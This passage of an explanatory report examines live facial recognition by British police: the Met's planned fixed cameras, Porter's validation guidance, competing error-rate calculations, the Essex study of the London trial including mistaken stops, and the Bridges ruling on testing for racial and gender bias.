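Two months later the force announced fixed cameras for central London. Foot (2026), in *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*, reported that the force planned to attach dozens of them to street furniture by the end of the year and monitor them remotely. Liberty's director, Akiko Hart, called on the force to pause using the technology until there was a dedicated law. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) described the cameras as temporarily mounted, but Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition*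 (2026) reported that those due on Oxford Street in December would be permanent.

Under the 2024 policy, authorising officers should treat a deployment as less likely to be proportionate the more people's rights it affects. The Court of Appeal had given this little weight in *Bridges*, but the force has made it part of its own rules. A deployment on Oxford Street in the weeks before Christmas will affect a very large number of people.

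## Accuracy, bias and the officer's check on each match

### What Porter wanted forces to validate

The software will sometimes pick out the wrong person, however carefully a force draws up its watchlist, and an officer then has to notice the mistake. Porter addressed this in paragraph 11.3 of the 2019 guidance, quoted in Fussey and Murray's *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). He called the software "but one ingredient" of a surveillance system. He said that a person had to take part in the final decision and that forces had to validate the "overall process" as well as the algorithm.

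The Surveillance Camera Code also requires validation and human intervention. Porter took this to mean that a force must find out how good its officers are at spotting mistakes, although a force could read the requirements as two separate tasks, testing the software and then having an officer check its results. The Data Protection Act 2018 prohibits the police from using automated means alone to make a decision that significantly affects someone, unless the law requires or authorises it.

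Porter also set out a process for running pilots, adapted from a 2015 report on forensic science by the government's chief scientific adviser. But neither the passages that Fussey and Murray quoted nor the summary by Haddon-Cave and Swift includes a maximum error rate or an instruction to test for racial or gender bias. A force would have had to decide for itself to treat bias as part of validation, or as one of the human rights risks that Porter told it to assess.

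In his evidence to MPs, reprinted in the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's newsletter *April 2019* (2019), Porter called for national standards on deployment, equipment approval and performance, like those for number plate cameras, and for clear, independent evaluations. He repeated the call for "recognisable operating and technical standards" in *The debate on automatic facial recognition continues* (2019). No national standards existed during the trials, so each force had to decide for itself how many mistakes were acceptable.

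### Two ways of counting mistakes

Claims about the accuracy of facial recognition often conflict because people divide the same number of mistakes by different totals. Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera and 5 of them are on the watchlist. The software detects 4 of the 5 and also raises 10 false alerts. It wrongly flags 10 of the 9,995 people who are not on the list, or about 0.1%. But officers receive 14 alerts, and 10 of those, or 71%, are wrong.

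Passers-by can use the 0.1% to judge how likely they are to trigger a false alert, and an officer can use the 71% to judge how far to trust an alert. The rates differ so much because hardly anyone in the crowd was on the list. If 50 listed people had walked past and the software had detected 40 of them, the same 10 false alerts would have made up only 20% of the total, although the software was no better. The share of alerts that are false therefore depends partly on how well the police choose the location. Neither rate includes the listed person whom the software missed.

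Big Brother Watch's widely repeated claim that 98% of police matches were false seems to have counted errors as a share of alerts. People who disputed the claim preferred to count them as a share of all faces scanned, which gives a far smaller percentage.

In South Wales, PC Dominic Edgell reviewed 290 alerts from deployments between the 2017 Champions League final and June 2018. According to the Court of Appeal, 82 were correct and 208, or 72%, were false. The force did not routinely count faces, so nobody can calculate exactly what share of scanned faces triggered false alerts. If it scanned 200,000 of its estimated 500,000 faces in those months, the share would be about 0.1%, close to the rate in the invented example.

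### The Essex study of the London trial

Fussey, a sociologist at the University of Essex, watched the last six of the Metropolitan Police's ten test deployments, and Murray, a law lecturer there, led the legal analysis. The force let them into its control rooms, briefings and planning meetings, and refused none of their requests to speak to staff. A public research council funded the work. Fussey and Porter knew each other, since Fussey worked on Porter's national surveillance camera strategy and Porter gave an interview for the study. But the researchers checked their record of every stop against the one kept by the force's technical team.

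| Deployment | People on watchlist | Alerts | Right person stopped | Wrong person stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, 28 June 2018 | 489 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Stratford, 26 July 2018 | 306 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 2,226 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 2,226 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Romford, 31 January 2019 | 2,401 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Romford, 14 February 2019 | 1,996 | 16 | 3 | 5 |
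| Total | | 46 | 8 | 14 |

Fussey and Murray left out three alerts that came before the street teams were ready and one for a person whom officers had already stopped that day. Of the remaining 42 alerts, officers rejected 16 as not credible and tried to stop the person in the other 26 cases. They lost four people in the crowd and checked the identity of the other 22. The match was correct for eight of them and wrong for 14.

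At least three error rates can be calculated from these results. Cardiff University's evaluation of the South Wales trial had defined a false positive as an alert that the reviewing officer rejected, which would give London a rate of 38%. That definition misses every false match that the officer accepted. Of the people whose identity officers checked, 64% had been wrongly matched. The best-known figure, 81%, is the share of the 42 alerts that officers did not confirm as correct.

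Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that four out of five people identified as possible suspects were innocent. This claim goes further than the evidence, because nobody established who 20 of the 42 people were. The software's error rate was between 33%, if all the unchecked alerts were correct, and 81%, if all of them were false. It was probably nearer 81%, since some of the rejected alerts had matched a man with a woman or people of different ethnicities.

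A correct match did not always mean the police still wanted the person for the listed offence. Better software would not have solved this problem, because staff had to assemble the watchlists by hand from several databases, sometimes by taking screenshots of custody photographs and cropping them, and parts of a list could be out of date by the time it was ready. In two of the eight correct matches, the courts had already dealt with the offence that had put the person on the list. Officers let one person go and arrested the other for a lesser offence.

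The force set its threshold at 0.55, as the manufacturer recommended. The scores that Fussey and Murray listed for Soho and Romford suggest that this was low. A threshold of 0.61 would have prevented all nine mistaken stops there, since none of those matches scored above 0.60, but it would also have missed two of the eight correct matches. So few cases, examined in hindsight, cannot establish the best threshold, but they do show how much the choice mattered.

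### How officers handled the alerts

Officers were supposed to decide whether a match was credible "on the balance of probability", meaning more likely than not. Only 36% of the people they stopped were the right ones, but most would have been if officers had applied that standard well.

At Stratford, officers accepted all five alerts they could act on, and all five were wrong. Nobody rejected an alert until midway through the third deployment Fussey watched. Officers then grew more sceptical, but in Soho and Romford, nine of the 17 people whose identity they checked were still the wrong person.

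Their briefings may have contributed to this. Officers heard that an alert was never sufficient on its own, but one June 2018 briefing also described the technology as "100% effective" at spotting people on the list. They also had very little time. At Stratford, the street teams stood so close to the cameras that a person could pass them within seconds of an alert. On two days the radios repeatedly failed inside the van, and one officer ran out after a man he could not describe to his colleagues. It was the wrong man, and a later review found clear differences between the two pictures.

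Fussey and Murray concluded that officers had a "presumption to intervene". Control room staff sometimes radioed a description to officers on the street before they had finished comparing the faces. Each time, officers tried to stop the person, even when the control room later decided the match was not credible. During one disagreement in Romford, the team adopted a policy of intervening whenever opinion was split.

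Handheld devices were meant to provide a second check. They showed officers on the street each alert when the control room received it, and also displayed possible matches below the 0.55 threshold. Street officers never rejected a control room decision to stop someone, but they often overruled a decision not to. On the last day in Romford, they decided the outcome at least five times and were right twice.

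In one mistaken stop, five plainclothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists into a side street, where an identity check showed that he was not the person on the list. The control room judged the match not credible only after the officers had stopped him.

### Whether critics overlooked the human check

In evidence to MPs in March 2019, Porter complained of "erroneous reporting" about the technology's reliability. He said critics focused on the automatic matching and ignored that a person always intervenes before officers approach anyone. He wanted the police and the Home Office to develop a single narrative to counter these critics.

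He had a point about some of the statistics. A false alert that an officer rejects does little harm to the person concerned, and in London officers rejected 16 of the 42 alerts. Treating the share of alerts that were false as the rate of wrongful stops therefore exaggerates the problem.

The Essex study shows that the officers' check was much weaker than Porter assumed. It let through 14 mistaken matches, and the control room rejected at least one correct match. In the Romford schoolboy's case, officers on the street did not wait for the check. In 2024, a false alert still led to a confrontation with Shaun Thompson near London Bridge.

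Porter's guidance was sounder than his evidence. He had told forces to validate the whole process, and the Essex figures are the kind of results such validation would produce. The last four deployments in the table took place after he sent out the guidance in October 2018.

### The trial's design and legal basis

The force was running an experiment and a police operation at the same time. People can normally refuse to take part in an experiment, but in London avoiding the cameras could mean a detour of up to 18 minutes, and officers sometimes treated avoidance as suspicious. The first Romford deployment ended early because too many officers were busy with the arrests of people who had refused to walk past the cameras. Porter told the researchers that he had "never been entirely clear" about the scope of the police pilots, although he sat on the Home Office's biometrics board.

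Fussey and Murray also concluded that the force lacked an adequate legal basis. They thought the common law and the Protection of Freedoms Act were too vague to authorise the technology implicitly, especially as the force had published no clear rules on when it would use the cameras. The force's document setting out its legal basis was dated 23 July 2018, after five of the ten deployments, though an earlier version may have existed. They also found that the force had not properly considered alternatives or shown that the interference with people's rights was necessary. For both reasons, they thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the trial unlawful.

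No court ruled on the London trial, but judging by the outcome of *Bridges*, Fussey and Murray were probably too pessimistic about the common law and right about the lack of clear rules.

Thompson reported that the Metropolitan Police attacked the findings when the study came out in July 2019. The force had seen a draft and chosen not to use its right of reply. The researchers and the force's evaluators had also agreed to use the same statistics, so the dispute was presumably over how to interpret them.

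The force's own evaluation concentrated on technical performance. At each deployment, its evaluators monitored the software using a separate list of police officers, technical staff and others involved in the trial. Such a list can reveal missed matches because the evaluators can know when someone on it has walked past. In April 2019 the force ran another test using a watchlist of only volunteers, but its evaluators said this test offered limited lessons for real policing. Fussey and Murray's main criticism was that the force had no clear plan for judging whether the technology was useful to the police, even though this was one of the trial's stated aims.

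Porter accepted the study as independent. In the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *The State of Surveillance* (2019), published at the end of that month, he called for an independent review of the law on overt state surveillance.

### Bias and the equality duty

Facial recognition software can make few mistakes overall and still make most of them about one group of people. Fussey and Murray cited tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which compared 127 commercial algorithms using more than 24 million images. Accuracy varied with age, sex and ethnicity, and differed greatly between products. Software that works well on still photographs may also work less well on faces in a moving crowd.

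Under the public sector equality duty, a public body must consider such effects before it adopts a policy and while the policy remains in use. If it lacks the information it needs, it must take reasonable steps to get it. Parliament created an earlier version of the duty, covering race, in 2000, after the Stephen Lawrence Inquiry found institutional racism in the police. The duty governs how a body reaches a decision, so a force can breach it even if its software turns out to be fair.

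South Wales Police carried out an equality assessment in April 2017, before its trial began. Haddon-Cave and Swift considered this enough, because the force then had no specific reason to suspect that the software worked better on some groups than others. The Court of Appeal thought this reasoning "put the cart before the horse", since the equality duty is meant to make a public body look for problems it does not yet know about.

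The force relied on Edgell's review of its 290 alerts, which he said showed no bias by sex or ethnicity.

| | Alerts | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 (34%) | 124 (66%) |
| Women | 102 | 18 (18%) | 84 (82%) |

Alerts for women were wrong more often than alerts for men. Edgell explained that many of the false ones matched passers-by with the same two women on the watchlist, whose generic features resembled those of many other people. He classed the people in 98% of the correct alerts and 98.5% of the false ones as "white north European".

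The judges rejected Edgell's figures as proof because they covered only people who had triggered an alert. Checking whether the software is biased against women also requires knowing how many men and women walked past, which the figures don't show. If the cameras had scanned 60,000 men and 40,000 women, the false alerts in the table would amount to about 0.21% of each group, indicating no bias. If they had scanned 75,000 men and 25,000 women, a woman would have been twice as likely as a man to trigger a false alert.

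The figures on ethnicity are weaker still, because only about five alerts in total involved people who were not white, too few for a useful comparison. Fussey and Murray noted from the American tests that false matches are more likely between people of the same demographic group. If most people on a watchlist are white, most false alerts will probably involve white passers-by, even if the software is worse at telling Black or Asian faces apart.

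The judges accepted that the force could not supply the missing numbers, because its system deleted the data of everyone who did not trigger an alert. But they said the software might still have a built-in bias that "needs to be tested". A force could test for it with volunteers whose sex and ethnicity it already knows, without keeping data on strangers. The London Policing Ethics Panel suggested in 2018 that the Metropolitan Police could have measured errors in simulated conditions with volunteers.

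The force also argued that the officers' check guarded against bias. The judges replied that a check on individual matches had no bearing on whether the force had properly investigated the software. They added that people make mistakes too, and that judges in criminal trials have to warn juries about mistaken identification.

Paul Roberts, who worked for a subsidiary of NEC, the software's maker, said that NEC had trained it on roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. He would not reveal the exact composition of the data because it was commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, replied that without those details the force could not tell whether the data was biased. Jain could not say whether the software was biased either, and the judges did not try to settle the question.

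The judges held that NEC's wish for secrecy might be understandable but did not release the force from its duty, which it could not delegate to a supplier. South Wales Police had never checked for unacceptable bias, either directly or through an independent tester, and had obtained Roberts's statement only in response to the lawsuit. The force was only running a trial of the technology, but the judges did not accept this as an excuse. They thought that, if anything, gathering such information was more important before or during a trial than afterwards.

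The court therefore ruled that the force had not done enough to find out whether its software was biased, but did not decide whether it was. The judges hoped that every force planning to use the technology would do everything reasonable to make sure its software had no racial or gender bias. Forces would need to test more than once, because the equality duty is continuing and NEC typically released a new version of the algorithm each year. These updates also make the error rates from 2017 to 2019 a poor guide to the software that the police use now.
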